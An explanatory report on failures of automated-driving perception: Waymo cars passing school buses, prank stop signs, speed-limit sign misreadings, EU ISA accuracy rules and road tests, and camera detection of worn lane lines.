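Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, the car then sent a question to a human helper in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper wrongly answered "No", and the car drove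 past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the error is not limited to machines.

Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by the middle of that month, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Audacy reported that the NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation.

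On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the software update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, and that opening an inquiry is not a finding that the update failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no school-bus citation since March, though that period includes the summer holidays. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

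According to Waymo's explanation of its 2025 incidents, the cars had already responded to the school buses before passing them. They needed a better rule for when to move off, and a greater readiness to stop for octagons would not have prevented the incidents. This suggests that stopping for the T-shirt and passing the buses are not opposite errors on a single scale of caution.

Driver assistance can fail at the earlier step. Asianet Newsable describes a 90-minute drive in Los Angeles, documented by Forbes, in which a Tesla using FSD did not stop for a flashing school-bus sign. The car came from the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's system. A single drive chosen to expose faults can't show how often the system fails.

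### From accident to prank

Neither the school-bus billboard nor Burger King's signs were meant to stop Teslas, but once Burger King knew about the error, it offered people a reward for reproducing it. The Next Web objected that this encouraged owners to film with their phones when they should have been supervising the car.

Carr went further, because he wore the shirt to stop the cars. That meets the definition of an adversarial attack, although "prank" describes it better. He needed only an ordinary picture of a stop sign, not access to Waymo's software or a specially calculated pattern. The Jalopnik writer had once fooled a Mazda's sign recognition with marker pens and a misspelled sign. Other people have stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them, and security researchers have gone to more trouble by flashing stop signs on hacked digital billboards.

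A camera image of Carr's shirt does not show whether the wearer is stopping the car as a joke or by accident. Someone waiting for a bus in the same shirt could stop the same car. A defence that looks for evidence of tampering would find none in either case, but software that could tell a printed shirt from a hand-held sign would handle both.

Jalopnik suggests another approach, putting a machine-readable code on every genuine traffic sign. This would keep cars from mistaking most billboards and restaurant logos for real signs. It would do less against a prankster, who could copy the code by photographing a sign. Tying each code to a location would let cars reject copies used elsewhere, but this wouldn't work for the stop signs on school buses or in crossing guards' hands, which move.

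## Why do cars pick up the wrong speed limit?

To show the right speed limit, a car has to work out which road a sign is for, which vehicles it covers and when it applies.

Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, part of an owner's manual, lists about thirty situations in which the system may not work properly. Nearly all are ordinary, such as rain, tunnels, speed bumps, steep hills, winding roads, new roads and a vehicle close in front. A normal commute could easily include five or six of them. The list is good evidence of what Kia expects to go wrong but not of how often, because it gives no rates and a carmaker has legal reasons to mention everything it can think of.

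### One sign between two roads

A car on a main road with a limit of 80 km/h can pick up a 50 sign meant for an exit on the right if the sign stands on the strip of ground between the two roads. Kia warns about signs in this position. Honda's CR-V manual, available on ManualsLib, gives the similar example of a sign at the junction of a side road and a main road.

From 100 metres away, the camera detects a round 50 sign slightly to the right of the car's lane. A sign lowering the limit on the main road to 50 would look much the same, so the software needs another clue to tell which road the sign applies to.

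A car can use the sign's distance from the lane as a clue, since a sign further out is more likely to belong to the exit. But as with the oversized stop signs, software that assumes the wrong width will misjudge where the sign is. Suppose the sign is 90 cm wide, 100 metres ahead and 6 metres to the right. Software that assumed a width of 60 cm would place it 67 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, where a sign for the main road might well stand. The error shrinks as the car gets closer, but where the strip between the roads is narrow, the sign stands right beside both, and even its exact position doesn't show which road it belongs to.

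The sign may also face slightly towards the exit, which makes it look narrower than it is tall. A sign 30 pixels tall looks about a tenth of a pixel narrower when turned by 5 degrees, which is far too little to measure reliably, and about 2 pixels narrower at 20 degrees. The angle can help a car tell that a sign is meant for a side road that branches off sharply, but it hardly helps at a motorway exit. A bent post can narrow the sign just as much, and Kia's list includes bent signs.

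Some speed limit signs for exits have a small plate underneath with an arrow. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a prototype that looked for these plates. It correctly read about 90% of the main speed signs but detected only 80% of the exit plates. If such a system misses the plate under a 50 sign, it treats the sign as an ordinary one and applies the limit to the main road.

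A map can show that the exit has its own limit, but the car must determine which of the two roads it is on. They run only a few metres apart at first, and satellite positioning can easily be wrong by that much. Roads that cross above or below each other are even harder to tell apart. *Navigational Rule Derivation*, a 2016 paper on linking signs to roads by algorithm, predicts errors at tunnels and bridges unless the software has data on the level of each road.

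The car's path is the most reliable clue to whether it is exiting, but it comes late. The French prototype ignored the 50 limit until its camera detected the car crossing a lane line into the exit, so it needed a visible line. Kia warns of errors when drivers often use their turn signals in lanes next to an exit, which suggests that its software treats the signal as a hint that the car is leaving, although the driver may only be changing lanes.

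Taking the exit creates the opposite problem. The car is now on a road with a limit of 50, but the camera can still detect an 80 sign for the main road on its left. In test drives by Bargeton and colleagues, the map could also give 80 at that moment, because the positioning system still placed the car on the main road. The camera and the map then both gave the wrong limit, so no method of weighing one against the other could have recovered the right one.

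They solved this by making a car in an exit lane ignore any increase in the limit. However, some exits lead to faster roads, where the car could ignore a genuine increase for a while. The researchers left the case of a sign between two adjacent roads for future work, and Kia still lists such signs as a problem. Research on signs has often dealt only with reading them, and according to *SignEye* (2024), earlier methods did not connect signs to the car's position at all.

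### Numbers that mean something else

Kia and Honda both warn about speed-limit signs on other vehicles. Many lorries in Europe carry a round sticker showing their own maximum speed, which looks like a small road sign. Schwarzer, in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, an article for the German technology site heise, reports that some cars mistake a symbol on a trailer's tarpaulin for a limit. As with the truck that carried traffic lights, a car could identify many of these by how slowly they grow in the camera image, since a car at 100 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h approaches the sticker at only 20 km/h.

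Cars can also mistake other numbers on real signs for the maximum speed. Kia's American manual warns that the car may misread a minimum-speed sign, or take numbers on street signs and other signs for a limit. A route number such as 50 could be misread this way. On American highways, the minimum speed often appears in the same black lettering on white as the maximum. If a car took a 45 mph minimum for the limit on a 70 mph road, its reading would be 25 mph too low.

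Lazar and colleagues deal with a related case, the speed-limit disc printed on a larger information board. Their software treats a disc as part of a board if it lies inside the board's outline, is at nearly the same distance as the board and faces the same way. Later stages can then handle the disc differently from a sign on its own post.

A small plate under a sign can also restrict the limit to certain hours, weather or vehicles. The car must then read the plate and determine whether the condition holds. A rain sensor detects drops on the windscreen, but a limit "when wet" still applies after the rain has stopped. A clock is enough for a night-time limit but not for one that applies on school days. A car may also not detect that it is towing a caravan.

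Mercedes-Benz tells owners that its system cannot clearly determine whether such a restriction applies, and leaves the decision to the driver. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), from the European programme that rates car safety, similarly allows a car that cannot work out a conditional limit to show the ordinary limit with a notice that a conditional one exists. This informs the driver accurately but doesn't settle which speed the cruise control should use.

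### Unreadable signs and limits without signs

Honda says the figures on electronic signs may be hard to read. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that a Tesla Model Y had trouble with LED signs in road tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. Schwarzer's BMW iX2 read every sign correctly except one on an electronic gantry, when the sun was low. The LEDs in such signs usually switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, and a camera with a very short exposure can catch some of them while they are off. A stored map cannot supply the current limit, because operators change these limits during the day.

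Dirt and leaves make ordinary signs harder for cars to read. In *Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems*, a review for European motoring clubs, Unger and Schubert (2018) report that carmakers ranked vandalism, badly positioned signs and obstructions such as foliage as the main obstacles to reading signs. Signs at an awkward angle to the driver and confusion with signs on adjacent roads came next. The review also cites an estimate that a third of Germany's 25 million traffic signs are unreadable. This is probably on the high side, because it comes from a federation representing the road industry, which would gain from replacing them.

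Many limits do not appear on any speed-limit sign. In 44% of the German crashes that Unger and Schubert analysed, the limit followed from the type of place, such as a town or a motorway. In a 2025 guideline on digital maps, van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard call a limit "implicit" when a sign sets it without showing a number, or shows the number crossed out. The sign at the entrance to a German town, for instance, sets a limit of 50 km/h but shows only the town's name. Schwarzer wrote in 2024 that the Model Y did not recognise these signs.

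Even a sign that ends a speed limit can mean different things on different types of road. *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, an early design by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues for combining cameras and maps, sets out the German rules. Such a sign means no limit on a motorway, 100 km/h on a rural road and 50 km/h in a town. When the camera reads the sign perfectly, the system still needs the type of road to determine the limit, and that usually comes from the map.

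### When the camera and the map disagree

Maps go out of date. According to Schwarzer, many cars received new map data only about every 18 months. In September 2023 Wales lowered the default limit on most roads with street lighting from 30 to 20 mph. A car on an 18-month cycle that was last updated in August 2023 would have kept the old limits until early 2025. Euro NCAP now gives one point for updates at least every three months and two for a continuous stream of speed-limit data. Even an up-to-date map can be wrong about roadworks, and a car can look up the limit for the wrong road.

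Bahlmann and colleagues chose between the camera and the map by multiplying the camera's score for each limit by a weight from the map. The weight was 1 for the limit on the map and 0.7 for other plausible limits. In their example, the digits on an 80 sign on a motorway were printed off-centre, so the camera scored 60 slightly higher than 80.

| Possible limit | Camera's score | Weight from the map | Product |
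|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 80 km/h | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

Here the map corrected the camera's error. But if roadworks had lowered the limit to 60 that morning, the camera could have given the same two scores, and the map would have turned a correct reading into a wrong one. With these weights, the car uses the camera's reading of a new limit only if its score is more than about 1.4 times (1/0.7) the score for the old one. A smaller weight for limits that differ from the map's would suppress more camera errors, but the car would also be slower to register real changes.

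The design also assumed that the true limit is never higher than the one on the map, so it gave any higher limit a weight of zero. This is sensible for roadworks, which lower limits. But if an authority permanently raised a limit from 80 to 100, the car would reject the new sign until the next map update, however clearly the camera had read it.

Bargeton and colleagues instead used the sequence of events to choose between the camera and the map. Their system kept the last limit it had accepted from the camera, and switched to the map only when that limit had become too old and no nearby road had a different one. This avoids using the wrong road's limit at a fork, but the system can't use the map where two roads are easiest to confuse.

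In July 2026 Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km in Belgium. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car often displayed a limit of 50 km/h even when its screen showed that it had recognised 30 km/h signs. The camera had evidently read those signs correctly, so the error came later, when the system chose which limit to display. An old map that overruled the camera would produce this pattern, as would software that fell back on a general limit for towns. Tesla did not answer questions about the tests, and the cause is unclear.

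Combining map data with a camera does not guarantee accuracy. Euro NCAP says the MG ZS Hybrid uses both, yet an MG ZS was the least accurate of the three cars in Thatcham's tests.

### When cruise control follows the displayed limit

If the car only displays the limit, a mistake produces a wrong number and perhaps an annoying beep, but the driver still controls the speed. Many cars can also pass the limit to their cruise control, as Mercedes-Benz describes in its manual. Euro NCAP's scoring encourages this by giving eight points to a cruise control that uses the detected limit and five to a speed limiter that does. The maker may choose whether the driver has to confirm each new limit. Without confirmation, the driver has to notice the error and correct it while the car is already changing speed.

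In the fork example, a car on the main road that wrongly accepts the exit's 50 will slow down. At a moderate 2 metres per second squared, it drops from 80 to 50 km/h in about four seconds, while drivers behind expect it to continue at 80. The reverse error is probably more dangerous, because a car on the exit that accepts the main road's 80 will speed up, possibly towards a bend. Thatcham also warns of harsh braking or acceleration when the detected limit is implausible.

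Cars also miss changes in the speed limit or respond to them late. The German insurers' accident researchers, UDV (2025), had testers drive three electric cars on a route around Lake Constance. On rural roads they recorded 139 events in which, for example, the driver had to intervene or would have acted differently. In 12 of these the car missed the end of a limit and stayed too slow, and in 10 it missed a speed-limit sign and adjusted too late. On a danger scale from 0 to 10, the testers rated the first kind 1.6 on average and the second kind 3.4. Being too slow was mostly a nuisance on these roads, and the most frequent and more serious problems involved steering in bends.

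A limit that is too high matters more where people walk and cycle. Johanna.be found that the Tesla exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches it tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. With the same braking, a car needs more than twice the distance to stop from 44 km/h as from 30 km/h. The wrong limit on the display may not fully explain the speeding. Tesla says that FSD matches the speed of surrounding traffic, so the car might have driven too fast even if the display had been right. But a driver who glanced at the display would have seen a speed of 44 km/h and a limit of 50 km/h, and would have had no reason to intervene.

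## How accurate is the speed assistance that European law requires?

The European Union has required Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) in new car models since July 2022 and in every new car sold since July 2024. ISA works out the speed limit from cameras, maps or both, and warns the driver or limits the speed. There is an official accuracy standard for speed limits, and independent testers have begun to check cars on real roads, whereas most of the evidence on false traffic lights and stop signs comes from single incidents.

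*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the standard for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). An ISA system must display the speed limit, and must either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the car's speed down. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts.

### The 90% rule

In a test drive, the car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance. It must also be right for at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and other dual carriageways. This is distance-based accuracy, which the regulation writes as

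TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%,

where d_total is the distance driven and d_correct is the part of it with the right limit.

The drive is a 400 km loop on public roads. Each type of road makes up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% of the distance is driven in darkness. Testers may stop after 300 km if the running score has varied by no more than 5% either way over the last 50 km. The carmaker, the testing body and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand, and the testing body may accept the carmaker's data for some portions.

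A car that only just passes can therefore show the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km. Up to 20 of those can fall within 100 km of town driving, where limits change often and people walk and cycle. If each error in town lasted 400 metres, those 20 km would contain 50 errors.

A separate rule for individual signs requires the car to register a new limit no later than 2.0 seconds after passing the sign. In that time the car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. Testers check this with at least three signs that show the limit as a number and are not on the car's map, to make sure that cars notice temporary signs at roadworks. They do a similar check with at least three signs that set a limit without showing a plain number.

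The two-second rule is strict, but the test is a weak check of it. A car that registered only 74% of signs would still pass three independent trials about 41% of the time (0.74³). Its real chances would be higher, because the test signs are in good condition and testers must place them so that the car never has several in view at once, although cars often do at motorway exits.

### What the rule leaves out

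The car has to meet these requirements only when the sign has the standard design, size and position. The sign must not have significant damage, such as fading, bending, cracking or vandalism. Nothing may cover it, even partly, including foliage, snow, dirt or a cover that road workers have put there. The car must also have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow.

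The car also does not have to work out limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether it is towing a trailer; it may use the limit for the most common condition. On French motorways the usual limit is 130 km/h, or 110 in rain, so a car that displayed 130 in the rain would still score as correct.

These exclusions are reasonable in an approval test, since carmakers can't keep roadside signs clear of vegetation. But they mean that 90% is not an estimate of accuracy in everyday driving. A stretch of road whose sign is covered in ivy can apparently be left out of the calculation. If a tenth of all driving took place in excluded conditions, and a car that scored 90% in the test was right for half of that distance, it would be right for 86% of its everyday driving. Many cars may do much better than the 90% minimum, so their everyday accuracy could still be above 90%.

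Because the test excludes vandalised signs, a car can pass without any evidence of how it responds to a sign altered in a deliberate attack.

Many cars on the road are also older than the ones tested. Makers must ensure that the system stays accurate enough for 14 years and offer map updates at least once a year. The updates are free for the first seven years, after which the maker may charge a reasonable fee. Owners of older cars who don't pay will have an out-of-date map.

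### Three cars on British roads

In June 2026 Thatcham Research called for a change to the European test (Salisbury, 2026, *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*). Its testers had driven three cars for a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) over more than three weeks. They scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and by event, meaning the share of speed-limit changes after which the car displayed the correct limit. They disregarded delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

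| Car | Accuracy by distance | Accuracy by event | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 1 change in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | 1 change in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 1 change in 10 |

All three were above 90% by distance, though the MG only just. These totals don't show whether the MG would also have reached 80% on each type of road. The EU rule applies only to driving inside the EU, so a poor result in Britain would not prove that a car breaks the rule.

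The BMW was wrong least often, but neither percentage shows how large the errors were. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla's wrong limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much further out. He also said that the Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was not as good.

All three cars displayed limits that do not exist on British public roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph (the highest is 70). Some of the low numbers may have come from signs on private land, such as those at a car park entrance, that the cars wrongly applied to the road. According to Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Al-Ani wants cars to filter out any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country. This filter would be easy to add and would stop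 cruise control from accepting 100 mph. It would not catch a reading of 40 on a 30 mph road, and the Tesla's typical errors were about that size.

The test's weakness is that three models cannot represent the whole market. Autocar reports that, according to Thatcham, the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The best and worst of the three were 16 percentage points apart by event, so the other 90% could easily include systems that are better than the BMW's or worse than the MG's. The number of signs was large enough. If the cars shared the distance equally and the limit changed every 2 km, each car met about 1,200 changes, and chance alone would move the MG's 74% by only two or three percentage points.

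### How one drive produces two scores

Suppose a car drives 100 km and the speed limit changes 50 times. After 13 of the changes, the car shows the wrong limit for 700 metres each time. It is wrong for 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 km, so its accuracy by distance is about 91%. It is right after the other 37 changes, so its accuracy by event is 74%. The MG's two scores are almost exactly the same as these.

If every error starts at a change of limit, the two measures are related by

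distance error = event error × (ℓ/s),

where ℓ is the average length of an error and s is the average distance between changes. In the example, 26% × (0.7/2) gives 9.1%.

Under the formula, dividing each car's distance error in Thatcham's results by its event error gives ℓ/s, which is about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. The Tesla was wrong after nearly twice as many changes as the BMW, but its errors ended sooner. In many cases it may have shown the new limit late rather than missed it altogether. If the cars also made errors between changes, the errors that began at a change were shorter than these fractions suggest.

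The distance score depends heavily on the route. The same car, wrong for 700 metres after 26% of limit changes, would score 98% instead of 91% on roads where the limit changes every 10 km, although it is no better at reading signs. On a long motorway with a constant limit of 130 km/h, a car could score 100% by always displaying 130, without reading any signs.

The event score is less sensitive to this, and it measures accuracy when the driver most needs the information. Al-Ani suggested to Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event. Only one of the three cars, the BMW, would meet that minimum.

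### Why distance still matters

A score by event ignores how long each error lasts. If the car in the example misses only one of its 50 changes but then shows the wrong limit for the next 20 km, it scores 98% by event and 80% by distance. This car would fail the European test but easily pass one based only on events. If wrong limits lead people to drive at the wrong speed, showing one for 20 km is worse than showing it for a few seconds.

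Counting events also requires more decisions. Testers must decide whether a limit that appears three seconds after the sign is as serious a failure as one that never appears. At 50 km/h, the extra second beyond the tolerance is only 14 metres of driving. If testers check the display only when the real limit changes, a car that briefly picks up an exit's limit between changes keeps its event score, but its distance score still falls.

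Thatcham wants regulators to keep the distance measure, which Awan reports it considers a useful baseline, and to add a measure by event. That seems right, because each measure catches errors that the other can miss.

Neither measure distinguishes a displayed limit that is too high, usually the more dangerous error, from one that is too low. Because of the warning sounds, drivers are also likely to notice when the limit shown is too low but overlook many cases where it is too high. Under the EU rule, a car that relies on sound must start its warning after three seconds if the driver is at least 30% over the displayed limit. A driver doing a legal 80 km/h therefore hears a warning if the car wrongly shows 50, but a driver doing 80 in a 50 zone hears nothing if the car wrongly shows 80.

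### Euro NCAP's longer drive

Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* explains that, until 2025, the organisation checked speed assistance on a road route of only 100 km. According to Autocar, it judged the systems in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, to be "adequate", although in Thatcham's test the MG was wrong after more than two and a half times as many speed-limit changes as the BMW.

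Since 2026, Euro NCAP has required a test route of at least 2,000 km across three to five countries. The test cars carry their own lidar, radar and cameras to establish the true speed limit at each point. According to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, such a route means makers can't simply tune their systems for one or two countries.

Euro NCAP now scores accuracy by distance and by event. An event is any change in the real limit or the displayed one, so a car that briefly shows an exit's limit loses marks. The display must change within two seconds before or after the real limit does. The event score covers only the kinds of limit that the maker claims the system can handle, while the distance score covers all of them. If the maker doesn't claim that the system handles limits that apply in rain, missing those limits doesn't lower the car's event score.

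Highways make up at least 60% of the route in each country, and urban roads only 5% to 10%. A car could be wrong on every urban kilometre and still score 90% by distance, above the required 80%. The event score is therefore important for towns, but its pass mark is unclear. In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), a draft of the protocol, it was above 80%. The July 2026 version gives it as "> 80 -10%" without explanation. The MG's 74.3% would pass if that means 70%, but not if it means 80%. Thatcham used different roads and possibly a different definition of an event, so the comparison is only rough.

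Accuracy earns at most four of the 20 points for speed assistance, half as many as a cruise control that follows the displayed limit. This is odd, because such a cruise control depends on the displayed limit being right.

In the United States, IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) tests whether the system is available when the car starts, how it displays the limit and how it warns a driver who exceeds it. Testers work on a closed track so they don't have to speed on public roads. The test can identify cars with poor warnings, but it can't measure how often cars get the limit wrong in ordinary traffic.

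The recent road tests in Germany and Belgium don't fill this gap either, because they didn't produce an overall accuracy figure comparable to Thatcham's. Euro NCAP expects its new drives to generate thousands of test points, which should eventually allow a much better comparison between models.

### Do drivers leave it on?

On a 30 km commute where the limit changes every 2 km, a driver would encounter 15 changes. At Thatcham's rates, the MG would get about four of them wrong and the BMW one or two. Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors like these are why people turn the system off.

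He may be right, but a test of how well cars read speed limits can't show why drivers switch the warnings off. Some people will dislike the warnings even when the car has the correct limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, commissioned tests in which drivers found an audible warning irritating, and it predicted that many would switch it off. FERSI (2022), a forum of road-safety research institutes, published this criticism, which also listed the minimum accuracy as a problem with the final EU rules.

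The EU regulation requires carmakers to collect data that could help settle the matter. They must report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched on, how much of it drivers spend observing or overriding the displayed limit, and how long drivers wait before switching the system off. National approval authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission on 7 July 2024, and then at least every six months for two years.

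However, the figures don't measure accuracy. A driver who overrides the system may have spotted a wrong limit or may simply want to speed. Combining the data across models could also hide the most useful comparison, whether people switch off the less accurate systems more often. To find out, researchers would need figures for each model and road tests of the same models.

### Is ISA compulsory in Great Britain?

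ISA is not yet compulsory in Great Britain. Autocar and Awan both report that it has been mandatory in the UK since 2024, but this is true only of Northern Ireland. The Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) explains that the EU requirements took effect after Britain left the EU. They apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, which keeps some EU product rules in force there.

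Many new cars in Great Britain have the system anyway. Thatcham says makers usually build for the market with the most complex rules, so British buyers are likely to get cars made to the EU specification (Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations*). When the EU requirement took effect for all new cars, the motoring organisation RAC said it would be surprised if makers removed ISA from British cars, since that would add cost (RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*).

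On 16 July 2026 the government announced that it would require ISA and 17 other safety technologies in Great Britain. New models will have to comply 12 months after the legislation comes into force, and other newly registered vehicles will follow later, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026). *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life-saving technology*, by the road-safety charity Brake, gives the date for all new vehicles as "next year", which looks too early. The requirement will initially cover only mass-produced vehicles, as Bodyshop Magazine's *Government to mandate 18 vehicle safety technologies* reports.

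The Department for Transport proposed using the EU regulation as the technical standard for ISA. Unless the final legislation changes this, Britain will adopt the 90% rule by distance, with all its exclusions, soon after Thatcham's tests on British roads showed how much the rule can miss.

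## How worn can a lane line be before a camera loses it?

A car needs to detect lane lines the whole time it is helping to steer, whereas it passes a speed-limit sign only once. There is no single degree of wear at which every camera loses a line. One car's camera can detect a faded line that another's misses, and a camera can lose even a bright line in the rain.

### From paint to steering

The software first corrects the image for exposure and shadows, as Babić, Babić and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impact of Road Marking Retroreflectivity on Machine Vision in Dry Conditions*. It then looks for features that could belong to a line. The older method is to look for edges. A painted line on asphalt has two edges close together, where the image changes sharply from dark to bright and back. Newer systems use a neural network trained on labelled pictures to identify the pixels that belong to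 a line. A network can use more clues than brightness, so it can sometimes locate a line that is half worn away.

Next, the software fits a curve to these features, often of the form

y = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the distance ahead and y is the line's sideways position. The number a gives the line's position beside the car, b its angle to the car and c its bend. On a bend of radius R, the line moves sideways by about x²/(2R). If R is 500 metres, that is 0.5 metres at a distance of 22 metres and 1.9 metres at 44 metres. The far part of the line therefore reveals most about the bend, but it is also the hardest part to detect. On the camera used in the earlier examples, a dash 3 metres long and 15 cm wide covers about 16 by 14 pixels at 30 metres. At 60 metres it is 8 pixels wide and less than 4 tall.

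Finally, the software fills gaps in the line, using the curve from earlier frames or the line on the other side of the lane. This works well on a straight road. On a bend of radius R, a car that went straight through a gap of length L would drift sideways by about L²/(2R). With a radius of 250 metres, a 20-metre gap gives a drift of 0.8 metres, enough to take a 1.9-metre-wide car from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane to its edge. A 40-metre gap gives 3.2 metres. A car whose software continues the bend will drift less, but its error also grows quickly with the length of the gap.

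*Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), from a university in Vilnius, uses a simulation to show how abruptly lane keeping can fail. At 60 km/h on a gentle curve, the simulated car recovered after a gap of 19.5 metres but left its lane after one of 20.7 metres. The exact limit applies only to that model and road.

### What wear takes away

Road paint contains small glass beads that reflect light from the headlights back towards the vehicle. Retroreflectivity measures how much light a marking returns this way, and all figures for it below are in millicandela per square metre per lux. Traffic wears away both the beads and the paint.

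The camera depends on how much the line stands out from the road:

contrast ratio = brightness of the line / brightness of the road beside it.

Some researchers instead use Weber contrast, (line − road)/road, which is always 1 lower than the ratio line/road. A "contrast of 2" in one paper can therefore be a "contrast of 3" in another.

Suppose a fresh line has a retroreflectivity of 250 and the asphalt beside it has 25, so the contrast ratio at night is 10. After years of wear, a quarter of the line's surface remains and the rest is bare asphalt. The line now averages 0.25 × 250 + 0.75 × 25, or about 81, and the ratio is 3.3. In general, if a share f of the surface remains, a ratio of C falls to 1 + f(C − 1). The table also applies this formula to two daytime examples.

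| Conditions | Contrast ratio, fresh line | Contrast ratio, a quarter left |
|---|---|---|
| Night, asphalt | 10 | 3.3 |
| Day, dark asphalt | 3 | 1.5 |
| Day, pale concrete | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The same wear is much more serious on pale concrete by day, because the line had little contrast to lose.

Measurements on a German motorway show a similar gap between day and night. For *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (2025), Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues photographed nine 100-metre stretches. In their images, white lines were on average about six times as bright as the road on a dry night, but only 1.7 times as bright by day.

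At night, retroreflectivity predicted contrast in the image well. On dry roads it accounted for 91% of the variation in contrast among six flat lines and 76% among eight lines with a raised texture. By day, the standard measure of how bright a line looks in diffuse light did not predict contrast at all, probably because every line had already reached the maximum brightness the camera could record. The white lines also weren't badly faded. The worst scored 124 on this measure, and German guidelines recommend renewal at 104. The result therefore doesn't mean that fading is harmless by day.

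### How often do cars lose the line on ordinary roads?

On a reasonably well-marked road, cars detect the lines nearly all the time. *A review of SA line markings for suitability with lane support systems* (Elsegood and Mackenzie, 2023) reports an average detection rate of 97.8% for two cars recorded on Victor Harbor Road in South Australia. If that is a share of driving time, the cars detected no line for about 80 seconds in every hour. The likely causes of these gaps included shadows, newly formed lanes, unusual markings and places with no line. An earlier audit by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, covered 25,000 km in 2019, but cameras have changed a good deal since then.

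Indiana's figures were lower, but they come from a stricter test that required the car to detect the lines on both sides of the lane, so they don't show that Indiana's roads were worse than South Australia's. *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* describes a survey of more than 5,000 miles of interstate, in which the car detected both lines in 80.2% of lanes in 2020 and 92.3% in 2021.

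The most useful comparison between cars is *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut* (Shaon, Orlova and Jackson, 2024), which used dashboard videos from cars driven by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. Eight cars took part, but corrupt files and unclear videos left only five for analysis. The best car missed the left line in 0.9% of observations, and the worst missed it in 9.2%. The cars did not drive every road equally often, but their miss rates also differed on the same road, ranging from 0.2% to 5.4% on one stretch of Route 12 by day.

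The researchers had planned to compare detection before and after repainting, but painting delays limited the comparison to one site, a 4.84-mile stretch of the same route. The old lines there mostly had a retroreflectivity of 50 to 100, while the new centre line measured 150 to 200 and the new edge line 250 to 300. After repainting, the rate at which one car missed the left line by day fell from 11.4% to 4.9%, and another car's rate at night fell from 9.1% to 3.6%.

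Repeat drives make this apparent benefit of fresh paint less certain. On Route 2A, the second of these cars missed the left line in 6% of daytime observations in June and 16% in August, although nobody repainted it in between. At night, the car missed the line more often after repainting (12.7%) than on either of two nights before (8.4% and 4.8%). Shaon and colleagues found no apparent relationship between detection and the lines' retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast, but with so few matched drives they could easily have missed a moderate one.

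Tests around Minneapolis also found large differences between cars. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) drove four 2022 models through up to 37 sites for *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*. On one stretch of Interstate 35W, a Toyota RAV4 had trouble detecting the lines throughout, and its driver had to steer to stay in the lane. A Ford Explorer and a Tesla Model Y drove the same stretch normally.

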